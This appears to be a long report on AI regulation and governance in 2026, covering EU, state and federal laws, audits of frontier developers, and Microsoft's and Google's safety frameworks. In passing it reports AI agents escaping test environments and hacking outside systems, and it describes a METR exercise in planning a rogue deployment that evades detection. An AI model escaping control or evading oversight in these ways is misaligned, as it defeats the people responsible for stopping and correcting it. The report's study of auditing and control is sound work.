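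The amendment also strengthened some protections for individuals. From 2 December 2026, it bans AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material, according to AKOS, a Slovenian regulator. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the amendment gives companies a broader legal basis for using personal data to detect bias. A bank cannot easily check whether its tool treats ethnic groups differently if data protection law stops it from using ethnicity data. The amendment therefore made bias easier to detect, although it also delayed the duty to check for it. Orrick also reports that the amendment gives the AI Office a larger enforcement role.

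### Colorado's law and its replacement

In May 2024 Colorado passed SB 24-205, the first comprehensive state law on high-risk AI. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, the law would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which is unlawful unequal treatment caused by an automated system. They would also have had to run risk management programmes, carry out annual impact assessments and notify the attorney general of any discrimination. A bank with a good compliance programme would already have been doing much of this.

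Colorado's original AI law never took effect. Legislators first delayed its start from February to June 2026 (Bright Defense, *Colorado Rewrites Major AI Law Ahead of January 2027 Rollout*). They then replaced it with SB 26-189, which went from introduction to the governor's signature in two weeks in May 2026.

Colorado's new law applies from 1 January 2027 to automated technology that companies use in "consequential decisions" about people. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that it removes the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The law also drops the annual impact assessments. According to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*, it instead focuses on transparency, notice, record-keeping and human review. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

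The new law is broader in some respects. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) reports that it covers more financial and healthcare organisations, and that developers and deployers cannot use contracts to shift responsibility for discrimination claims to each other. Goodwin compares its consumer rights to those in the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 US law on credit records. Older laws against discrimination still apply.

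Suppose the bank's loan tool rejects an applicant in Denver. Under the new law, the applicant should get an explanation and a way to get human review. But each applicant sees only one decision. If the tool rejects one ethnic group slightly too often, only someone who compares thousands of applications will notice. The impact assessment that Colorado abolished was meant to make the bank do that. Goodwin expects companies to keep using governance frameworks and standards as evidence of reasonable care, so some banks may make the comparison anyway.

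### Three state laws on frontier models

California's frontier law, SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026 and is a milder successor to SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, found that after the controversy over SB 1047, several states' frontier bills focused more on transparency and less on liability. Colorado later made a similar change to its discrimination law, so in this respect the two kinds of law moved in the same direction.

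SB 53 applies to developers whose models took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Master of Something's *The AI Regulation Map*. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties. California's Legislative Analyst's Office says they must publish a safety framework every year describing how they identify, assess and reduce major risks. They must also report on each new model they release.

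Some information goes only to the state. The bill's text, reproduced by the law firm Sidley, requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any catastrophic risk they find in their internal use of a model. Serious incidents must be reported within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat, according to an analysis by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). Employees who report certain dangers have whistleblower protection.

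Each developer writes its own framework, and the law does not set how safe a model must be, but a developer can be penalised for breaking its framework once it is published. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, defends this approach on the grounds that the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. The developer must also explain in its framework how it uses national and international standards. This gives compliance standards a small place in frontier law, as the institution-building view would predict, though a developer could satisfy the requirement with a few paragraphs.

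*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment study by Marta Ziosi and 12 others, examines how to put SB 53 into practice and presents the law as a way to gather evidence. Developers know most about their models, so the state trusts them to choose their safety practices, then uses their disclosures to check their claims and write better rules later. The study recommends that California build its evaluation capacity and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. One author has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, and another has joined Anthropic.

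New York passed its RAISE Act in late 2025, and Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* finds the definitions, requirements and enforcement in these two laws and California's nearly identical, except that Illinois also requires independent audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but large developers have until 2028 to meet the framework and audit duties. Lawmakers told Capitol News Illinois (Dougherty, 2026) that the three states make up roughly 40% of the US AI market. Few developers could give up that much of the market, so the three laws may work much like a national standard.

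### Triggers, disclosure and protection

| Law | What triggers the duties | What companies must disclose | Whom it mainly protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk rules | The system's use | Registration of many systems in an EU database; notice to people affected by certain decisions | People the system assesses or could injure |
| EU systemic-risk rules | The model's capability, with computing power as a first test | Safety information for the AI Office; technical information for companies that build on the model | The public |
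| Colorado's new law | Use in a consequential decision | Notice and explanations to consumers | People affected by the decision |
| California, New York and Illinois frontier laws | Computing power, with extra duties for large developers | Safety frameworks and reports on new models | The public, and employees who report dangers |

The frontier laws give members of the public no personal right to an explanation or a review. That makes sense, because the victims of a catastrophe, unlike loan applicants, cannot be identified in advance.

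The definitions also separate the two kinds of harm. SB 53 covers risks such as "serious injury to more than 50 people" or $1 billion in damage, according to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*. A tool that unfairly refused loans to 50,000 people would do great harm but would not meet that definition. Illinois law counts only harm that comes from help with weapons, an autonomous attack or a model escaping its developer's control, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains.

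Computing power is a poor measure of capability. Carnegie reports that critics of SB 1047 feared its threshold would catch routine development while missing smaller models that had gained worrying abilities through more efficient training. Zweifel-Keegan writes that experience has since shown that a model's training compute doesn't neatly match its capabilities. A dangerous model could therefore fall outside a frontier law. This is less of a problem for a use-based law, which covers a lending tool however much computing its model needed.

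### California's expert report

In September 2026, after AI agents had escaped test environments that summer, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend stronger rules for frontier AI. He had just turned down a tougher law, according to the headline of Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Orders California Agencies to Develop New AI Safety Plans* (2026).

The result, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, appeared on 18 November. The state's Government Operations Agency developed it in consultation with the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts, though people often call it the experts' report. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists the experts as Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer; Gillian Hadfield, a professor who works on AI alignment and regulation; Alondra Nelson, a former acting head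 of the White House science office; and Rob Reich, who helps teach the Stanford course that covers both fields. Nelson had earlier led work on the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which dealt with discrimination and privacy. At least two of the four have therefore worked on both kinds of risk.

The report recommends that the state set the minimum safety standards, instead of leaving them to each developer. Independent bodies would test models during training, development and deployment. Developers would have to report more kinds of incidents and prepare verified plans for shutting a model down. In an emergency, the state could order an immediate shutdown. SB 53 contains none of these powers. But a shutdown order would not affect stolen copies of a model.

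The report also covers recursive self-improvement. Zweifel-Keegan writes that developers would have to disclose how far they had automated their research and what share of their computing power the automated work used. The governor's office describes a power to cap such work. Charlie Bullock of the policy organisation LawAI, quoted in Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026), calls it a ban. The difference matters because a state could hold a power to cap automated research for years without using it.

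Legislators still have to turn these recommendations into law. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly when he takes office in January 2027.

### The federal bills

Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious proposals as of 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee evaluations of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones.

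| Proposal | Who tests the models | Main powers |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Independent organisations | Can block dangerous models, but sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding standards, liability for a model's unintended actions, and limits on how fast capabilities grow |

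Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, and it is the only one with a Republican sponsor. It is still a discussion draft, and most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law. It would give large new powers to the small federal AI centre formerly called CAISI, which could hardly place evaluators inside every frontier developer without many more staff.

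A narrower bill, the RSI Safety Act, has sponsors from both parties. Zweifel-Keegan explains that it would require developers to report quarterly on how much of their research they have automated and how closely people supervise it.

### Did one kind of law displace the other?

Colorado passed its discrimination law in May 2024, and Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the frontier bill, that September. In 2026 the pattern reversed. Colorado replaced its law on 14 May, Illinois enacted its frontier law on 6 July, and the EU signed its postponement on 8 July. From these dates alone, legislators might seem to have been giving up one kind of law to get the other.

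Three different legislatures made these decisions, and none of them clearly traded weaker rules on one kind of risk for stronger rules on the other. Colorado weakened its discrimination law without getting a frontier law in return. Illinois kept its rules against discriminatory AI in employment, which took effect in January 2026. In the EU, the duties for the most capable models had already applied for almost a year, so their supporters did not need to offer a delay in other rules to get them.

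Colorado's retreat also has other explanations. LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* lists a lawsuit from Elon Musk, an intervention by the US Department of Justice and a federal court injunction. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler mentions an executive order from President Trump challenging state AI laws, and reports that the state's attorney general had said he would not enforce the old law while the new one was pending. ArentFox Schiff adds that critics thought the law would stifle innovation. Musk founded the frontier developer xAI, so someone with a stake in frontier AI helped defeat a compliance law. However, a developer opposing regulation is different from frontier safety replacing compliance.

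The frontier laws faced some of the same opposition. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that the federal government actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI, and The New Republic describes SB 53 as an immediate target in Washington. The laws more likely survived because they place fairly light duties on a few very large companies. Colorado's original law would have affected many ordinary employers and lenders, who had more to lose from it. OpenAI endorsed the state frontier laws as the basis for a national standard. The break-ins of summer 2026 probably helped the later proposals in California and Congress, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act had already passed by then.

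California's record is the best evidence that one government can work on both kinds of risk. *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026) commissioned the November report. It also cites an order Newsom issued in March, less than six months earlier, to protect civil rights and privacy when the state buys and uses AI.

Illinois provides a small piece of evidence on the other side. Its frontier law, Davis Wright Tremaine reports, reserves AI regulation to the state. If courts interpret this broadly, Chicago could not pass its own rules on hiring software. A law about catastrophic risk would then have blocked local protection against discrimination, though the state legislature could still pass such rules itself.

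Legislative time is scarce in Congress. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. A frontier bill could take time from a bill on discrimination, but neither kind had reached the floor by then.

A more direct trade would be a federal frontier law that overrode state AI laws in general. Frontier safety would gain national rules, and people in Colorado could lose their right to an explanation. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups opposed this kind of bargain in September, when they urged the Senate not to give up strong state laws "in exchange for weaker federal standards". The signatories included frontier safety organisations, such as the Future of Life Institute, and consumer groups, such as Consumer Reports. Their letter does not mention discrimination, so it is better evidence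 that they all want to protect state laws than that they share a programme.

The three main federal proposals would all leave stronger state laws in place. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling". To win votes, Congress could still add a clause overriding state laws. If it did, whether frontier safety groups opposed the bill would be a much stronger test of displacement than the dates of events in 2026.

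## Whether compliance auditors can check frontier developers

Compliance auditors can check whether a frontier developer followed its own safety procedures, but few could judge whether those procedures were good enough. Illinois will require annual audits of large frontier developers from 2028, and six companies have agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. Neither arrangement settles who is qualified to do the audits.

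### What an audit can establish

An auditor starts from a criterion, which is a rule in a law, a standard or the company's own policy. They then gather evidence from records, interviews and tests, and give an opinion on whether the company met the criterion. The opinion can cover how a control was designed, whether it operated, or whether the outcome was safe.

An auditor could judge from the documents whether the rule that led OpenAI to restrict internal work on Astra has gaps. The auditor could also check access records from August 2026 to see whether staff followed the rule and stopped the work that OpenAI had paused. An auditor could do both without establishing that releasing Astra was safe, because staff could have followed every rule while their tests missed an ability or their safeguards were too weak.

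Auditors of technology companies already distinguish between how a company's controls are designed and how they work in practice. American accountants issue two types of SOC 2 report on how a company protects its customers' data. One covers the design of the controls on a particular date, and the other also covers how they worked over a period of months.

Safe outcomes are the hardest to establish, partly because auditors rely on samples. Suppose a developer decides thousands of times a year whether to give a customer access to restricted cyber functions. An auditor checks 25 of these decisions at random and finds that all were right. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of a sample with no errors is (1 − p)²⁵, which is 5% when p is about 11%. The auditor can therefore rule out only failure rates above about 11% at the usual 95% confidence level.

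| Random sample with no failures | Highest failure rate still compatible with it |
|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A company might tolerate an 11% failure rate in one control if other controls catch the mistakes. But that rate is nearly useless as a bound on unsafe outcomes, because it would allow more than 500 wrong decisions out of 5,000, and a single one might let in someone planning a catastrophic attack. Ruling out a failure rate above one in a million would take about three million cases with no failures.

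Random sampling is also better at finding ordinary mistakes than weaknesses an attacker could exploit. An attacker looks for the request that the safeguards handle worst, and a sample of typical requests will probably not include it. Decisions to release a major model are so rare that an auditor could examine every one, which would eliminate sampling error, but the auditor would still have to decide whether the developer's judgement was sound.

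*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes compliance reviews, which check whether a company follows its safety framework, from adequacy reviews, which check whether the framework is good enough. By May 2025, Anthropic and G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, had committed to compliance reviews. These reviews have some value even if they don't assess adequacy. The paper cites research that people work more carefully when they expect an audit, and that employees may tell a reviewer about problems they have kept from senior managers.

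### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and models that break into other systems.
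- An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Large American companies check their financial accounts in much the same way, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside accounting firm and an audit committee. The accord applies this structure to the dangers that frontier safety deals with.

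The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The signatories left open the possibility of later laws. Microsoft, which has its own frontier safety framework, did not sign.

Basu also mentions a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, the company already had people who could see the problem, but it needed someone who could take the warning past the executives. This is the best argument for letting an outside auditor report directly to a board committee.

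The accord had no dates until December, when the White House published a timetable. According to Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a first board committee meeting on compliance. SpaceX replaces xAI in the December list.

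Under these deadlines, a company may have to hire its auditor a month before it has standards for the auditor to apply. The auditor could use that month to point out weaknesses early, but an auditor who helps to write the standards will later be checking their own work. The companies also had only four weeks between the announcement and the hiring deadline to vet people who may see some of their most sensitive secrets. No deadline applies to the audits themselves, so a company could hire an auditor on time and publish nothing for years.

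### What the states require

Illinois is the first state to require frontier developers to have annual independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, 2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) says the auditor must decide whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law, assess its internal controls and governance, identify any material breaches and recommend improvements where appropriate. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted version, and give the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

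This is mostly a compliance review. For example, the developer has to assess the risk that a model used inside the company might evade human oversight. An auditor can easily confirm that the assessment exists, but needs much more expertise to judge whether it is any good. The duty to assess internal controls gives an ambitious auditor a reason to go further, though a cautious one could probably check only the paperwork.

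Auditors must have suitable expertise, avoid specified conflicts of interest and follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have such standards for financial statements, but there is no established equivalent for frontier models. The Chicago Tribune column *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026) argues that the law describes "a profession that does not exist". The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, found a similar problem in OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, where several of the listed duties, including third-party audits, depend on other things being in place first.

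Other states have started by considering how to oversee the auditors. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes two California bills from 2026. SB 813 has a state agency convene working groups to set standards for independent verifiers. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bans unregistered firms from offering AI audits. The bills began separately, but their sponsors amended them in June to work together, according to MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* (2026). Virginia has told a legislative commission to study how the state could license auditors. The Transparency Coalition testified for the California bills, so its account is a supporter's.

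California's ban on unregistered firms seems to cover AI audits in general. If so, a firm that checks hiring software for bias and one that tests models for hacking ability could appear on the same register. That would bring the two fields closer administratively, but buyers would need to know which kind of work each firm can do.

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), an overview of state, federal and industry plans, explains why good standards will be hard to write. Outside assessors have fewer conflicts of interest than a company's own staff and can bring different expertise. But it is "notoriously difficult" to build tests that measure what they are meant to measure. Assessors also struggle to predict how people will use a system, and experts disagree about which risks matter most. Legislators have begun to require audits although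 there is no settled way to do them.

### The case for existing audit firms

Audit firms already have rules for the parts of this work that are not specific to AI. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), Patrick Sullivan, a vice-president at the audit firm A-LIGN, calls for such rules under the White House accord. He argues that a credible audit market protects both the public and careful auditors, whom competitors could otherwise undercut by doing less. Undercutting is a real danger, because a developer that only needs to say it has hired an auditor has little reason to pay for a thorough one.

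Desai (2026) runs Schellman, which assesses companies' cybersecurity and AI management. In *Schellman CEO*, she points out that the accord does not define independence, set qualifications for auditors or deal with conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore both keep their promise with audits of very different quality. An auditor might assess controls it helped design, or agree to a scope that leaves out the main risks. Customers might still take its favourable report as approval of the whole system.

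Her remedies come from ordinary auditing. Assessors would disclose their business ties before they start, work to defined criteria, explain their methods and have other professionals review their work. They would also need to be free to report bad news, so that an auditor who finds a serious security flaw can stand by the finding even if the developer tries to narrow the audit's scope.

Sullivan and Desai both have a commercial interest in this argument. Sullivan's profile on A-LIGN's website appears alongside advertisements for SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001 audits, and Desai discloses that Schellman sells the kind of assurance she recommends. Strict accreditation rules would favour firms that are already accredited. Their criticism of the accord is still convincing, since anyone can check that it does not define an independent auditor.

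The record of financial auditing is less reassuring than its defenders suggest. The Transparency Coalition cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving the accounts of the energy company Enron, as proof that auditors are punished severely for failure. But the threat of ruin did not stop Andersen from approving those accounts. Investors at least learned of the fraud and could punish the firm. If an auditor wrongly approved a model that later caused a catastrophe, punishing the auditor would do little for the victims.

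Existing firms are also adding technical tests to their work. In October 2026 the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) announced a joint product that combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC's certification of AI agents. Desai notes that testers repeat the technical tests every quarter. Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that the partners describe the product as a review of "business risk". Such a review may leave out dangers to people other than the buyer.

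### The case for specialists, inside and outside

Desai accepts that assurance professionals and technical evaluators know different things, and that neither can assess every part of an AI system. Technical evaluators have the stronger claim to do an audit when it must find dangers the developer missed, because they know how to bring out a model's full abilities and how a model might deceive a tester.

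Brundage and colleagues propose audits that would combine this expertise with a review of the whole company, including its security and how it makes decisions. They describe four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice. They want the leading developers to reach the second soon, where auditors see more confidential information and rely less on what the company tells them. The top two are not yet feasible, and an auditor could rule out serious deception by the developer only at the highest level. Any audit in the next few years will therefore have to take some of the developer's statements on trust.

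They also want audit findings to expire when the facts behind them change. Illinois's annual audit looks slow by this standard. OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks after first warning that it might be at the Critical level, and an annual audit might examine that decision many months after customers started using the model.

METR has tried a more intensive approach. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), it assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. The main concern was a rogue deployment, in which agents run inside a company without its knowledge or permission. As part of this work, a tester spent three weeks embedded at Anthropic. According to Wiblin in *Landmark new METR report*, the tester had to imagine being an evil version of Claude and work out how to start a rogue deployment without getting caught.

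An embedded tester can discover things that a document review would miss, such as an approval step that busy engineers habitually skip. METR also says in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) that its access let it state an upper limit on the risk without the caveats it had needed in earlier projects. That limit is an opinion about outcomes, which a compliance audit would not give. METR now considers regular assessments of a whole company much more promising for this kind of risk than assessing each model separately at release.

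The pilot still depended on the goodwill of the four companies, and it covered one month and one kind of risk. METR was also assessing its own work when it reported how well the method worked. Specialists have interests too. Staff of METR, Apollo Research and AIUC helped write the Brundage paper, and all three organizations stand to gain influence or business if outside evaluation becomes normal.

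### Skills, access, independence and payment

It is easier to combine the skills a review needs from several firms than to find them all in one. Homewood and colleagues compare accounting, evaluation, consulting, security, AI audit and law firms as possible reviewers and suggest three versions of a compliance review.

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Big Four accounting firm | Big Four firm and an evaluation firm | Big Four firm and subject experts |
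| Evidence | Documents on how the company governs itself | Also internal procedures and staff interviews | Also how procedures work in practice, and technical evidence |
| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| If the company has broken its rules | No delay to its plans | Some plans wait until it complies in a few key areas | Some plans wait until it complies in key areas |

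A Big Four firm (Deloitte, EY, KPMG or PwC) appears in all three versions, even though the paper comes mostly from people who work on frontier AI policy. This is good evidence that auditing skills carry over from compliance, as the institution-building view predicts. But the cheapest version leaves out the specialists, and a developer that wanted only to satisfy the White House accord could choose it.

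Access may matter more than the auditor's profession. An accountant with access to training records might learn more than an expert who can only question the model. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, warns that without deeper access, outsiders may soon struggle to verify claims about loss of control.

Developers have legitimate reasons to be careful about giving auditors access. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents involving third parties at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. An auditor's laptop could expose a model's weights or a description of its weak points. Companies can reduce this risk by vetting reviewers, logging which files they open and keeping the most sensitive documents in a secure room. Lawyers may also make access harder. Cooley warns that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and advises developers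 to review the role of legal privilege, which can keep documents confidential. That is normal legal advice, but a developer could use privilege to withhold the records an auditor most needs.

Developers have so far kept much of the control over outside checks. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), their industry body, says third-party assessments can confirm safety claims, add independent methods and supplement its members' expertise. It recommends them "where appropriate", which in a voluntary system leaves the choice to the developer. METR had a better arrangement for its pilot, because it could state that the companies had not removed anything important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report. Readers of a redacted audit report from Illinois would benefit from the same statement.

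Embedded evaluators get the best access but may find it hardest to stay independent. They work beside the people they are judging, may come to share their assumptions, and may hope for a job at the developer. Brundage and colleagues recommend a waiting period for anyone who moves between a developer and an auditor, in either direction. They also propose a supervisory body, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of listed US companies, that could withdraw an audit firm's accreditation.

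Payment is a problem for both accountants and specialists. Under both the accord and the Illinois law, the developer hires its own auditor and can look for a more lenient one the following year. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls the current assessment system unsustainable. METR relies at least partly on donations, which makes it less dependent on the companies, but donations would be an unreliable way to fund audits that the law requires every year. Illinois already charges large developers a fee to help cover the cost of administering its law. The state could use a similar fee to pay auditors and assign them to developers itself, so that no auditor would depend on pleasing a client.

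### Convergence in form or in substance

So far, the two fields have converged mainly in form. The White House accord gives frontier developers the internal controls, audits and board committees of an ordinary large company, and Illinois has added a yearly opinion on compliance. None of these measures requires anyone to find out whether a model is dangerous. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reported the accord to the IAPP's privacy professionals the day after it was signed, and many of them would recognise its structure from their own jobs.

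The accord's phrase "auditor or evaluator" is broad enough that one company could keep its promise by hiring an accounting firm to read its policies, and another by hiring specialists to attack its models. If regulators treated the two reports as equally good proof of safety, they could reward symbolic compliance.

Corporate compliance and frontier safety show some signs of converging in substance. Homewood and colleagues want accountants and evaluators on the same team, and AIUC, whose staff helped write the proposal for frontier audits, now has a joint product with the accountants' professional body. These are still proposals and a new commercial service, and there is no published example of a joint team auditing a frontier developer's whole safety programme.

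Auditing frontier developers is unlikely to displace much compliance work, because a handful of developers will need only a small part of the audit industry. Specialists who can test AI agents are scarcer, however, and banks may have to compete for them.

The redacted reports that Illinois requires should provide much better evidence. Readers will see whether auditors ran their own tests or only checked the developer's records, and whether they ever concluded that a developer had failed. The strongest evidence that the audits are substantive would be a developer delaying a release because of its auditor's findings.

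## How companies manage both, and what AI agents change

Microsoft and Google each have a special track for frontier models within a wider system that reviews all their AI. At Microsoft the same executives oversee both, while Google has published less about who decides. AI agents bring responsible-AI compliance and frontier safety closer, because ordinary companies now have to limit and stop software that acts by itself. But the risk most deployers face is that an agent does something unauthorised, which is a much smaller problem than a frontier model that people can't stop.

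### Microsoft's two linked tracks

Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI reviews the uses of AI that are most likely to harm people. The company's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) lists three triggers for a "Sensitive Use" review: a serious effect on someone's legal status or opportunities in life, a risk of significant injury, and a threat to human rights. A loan tool would probably meet the first. Microsoft reviewed more than 450 such cases in the year to June 2026, and over 30% involved agents or similarly autonomous systems.

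Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) covers the company's most capable models. Staff test each model's general abilities, such as scientific reasoning and software engineering, several times during training and again before deployment. A model that does well enough gets a closer assessment, in which evaluators rate it low, medium, high or critical for each dangerous capability. They may fine-tune the model or give it extra tools to find out the most it can do.

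Microsoft can release models rated low or medium risk under its ordinary responsible-AI rules. A model rated high or critical needs more safeguards and a second assessment, and Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it cannot reduce the risk enough. The executive officers in charge of the company's whole AI governance programme, or their delegates, make the final decision.

The two reviews also inform each other. Microsoft's general Responsible AI Standard has extra requirements for frontier models, and a team that follows them should also meet the frontier framework's expectations. The documents that accompany a frontier model, in turn, have to mention remaining risks such as bias, which depend on how people use the model. Customers and other Microsoft teams can then test for those risks in their own products.

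Microsoft also receives reports of problems through a shared channel, its security response centre, which handled more than 600 AI safety or security cases in 2025. The most frequent subjects of the reports it received included chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, as well as attacks that trick a system into running an intruder's commands.

Microsoft is the best example so far of compliance and frontier safety using the same institutions, because the two share executives, standards and incident reports. These documents are better evidence of who is meant to decide than of how the system works under pressure. The 450 reviews would be more informative with a count of the launches they blocked or changed. The documents also don't show whether compliance or frontier safety gets priority when there are too few engineers for both.

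In February 2026, Microsoft added loss of control to the list of dangers its framework tracks, but it has not yet set thresholds for it. The company does have thresholds for a model's ability to work alone. For example, it rates a model high if it can complete a range of tasks that would take a person several days and recover from complex errors along the way. These thresholds measure how much a model can do without help, not whether people can still stop it.

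The framework also covers only Microsoft's own frontier models and other developers' models that Microsoft has fine-tuned using more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Many Microsoft applications can run on another developer's model with much less modification. Microsoft then reviews the application but depends on the other developer for much of what it knows about the model, as a bank would.

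### Google's launch reviews

Google reviews models and applications separately. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases, while applications go through central expert reviews and several forums of their own. An AGI Futures Council of senior managers and members of the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, advises on long-term risks and opportunities. Google is less explicit than Microsoft about how findings pass between the two kinds of review.

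It is also less clear who can stop a release. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model that has reached a dangerous threshold can be released only once the "appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a GovAI staff member writing in a personal capacity, objects that the framework does not specify who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. The Launch Review forum is the most likely body to have that authority, but outsiders cannot be sure. An employee with a serious concern should know which body is required to hear it.

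The same reviewer cautiously welcomes Google's decision not to write a separate framework for its legal duties. Anthropic and OpenAI published additional documents to satisfy California's law and the EU's rules. With a single framework, a company's lawyers and evaluators can work from the same thresholds, but the company may promise less in a document that regulators can enforce.

Google is ahead of Microsoft in setting a threshold for loss of control. A model reaches this threshold if it can discover enough about its surroundings, and evade basic oversight well enough, that Google cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Google must then periodically assess the risk, including from its own high-risk internal uses. For misuse, Google's framework requires deployment safeguards only when outsiders get access. The difference makes sense because a criminal usually needs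 access to the model, while a misaligned model could do damage from inside the company.

Google's latest flagship model, Gemini 4 Argon, illustrates both concerns. On 30 September 2026, Google withheld it from the public and restricted access, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, assesses misuse and loss of control separately. It finds that automating some parts of AI research has not significantly accelerated the whole process. It also covers tests for cheating and overreach, which should interest businesses that plan to give an agent access to their accounts.

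### A developer that sells to businesses, and a company that buys

Cohere sells its models mainly to businesses, and METR lists it among the 12 companies with a published frontier safety framework. *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* includes case studies of seven companies' AI governance programmes, and Cohere is the only one of the seven on METR's list.

Cohere's frontier framework covers illegally discriminatory outputs, possibly because of its customers' needs. A bank buying a model, for example, has a legal reason to ask about discrimination. Selling to companies that deploy models can therefore bring compliance topics into a frontier developer's safety work, but it adds little pressure to test for catastrophic risk.

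Mastercard has no frontier model of its own, so its governance starts with a proposed use of AI. The council that reviews its high-risk systems can reject the use, ask for changes or choose another supplier, but it has no power over the model's training.

Microsoft now has rules for when it is in Mastercard's position. In 2026 it added a Deployer Chapter to its general standard, covering outside AI applications that it uses or offers to customers. Staff must study the developer's documentation, record the application in an internal register, assess how people might misuse it, and plan for incidents. Someone must be able to override or halt it. Microsoft applies similar practices when its employees use its own AI, so a frontier developer's routine for using AI can look much like a bank's.

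### When models left their test environments

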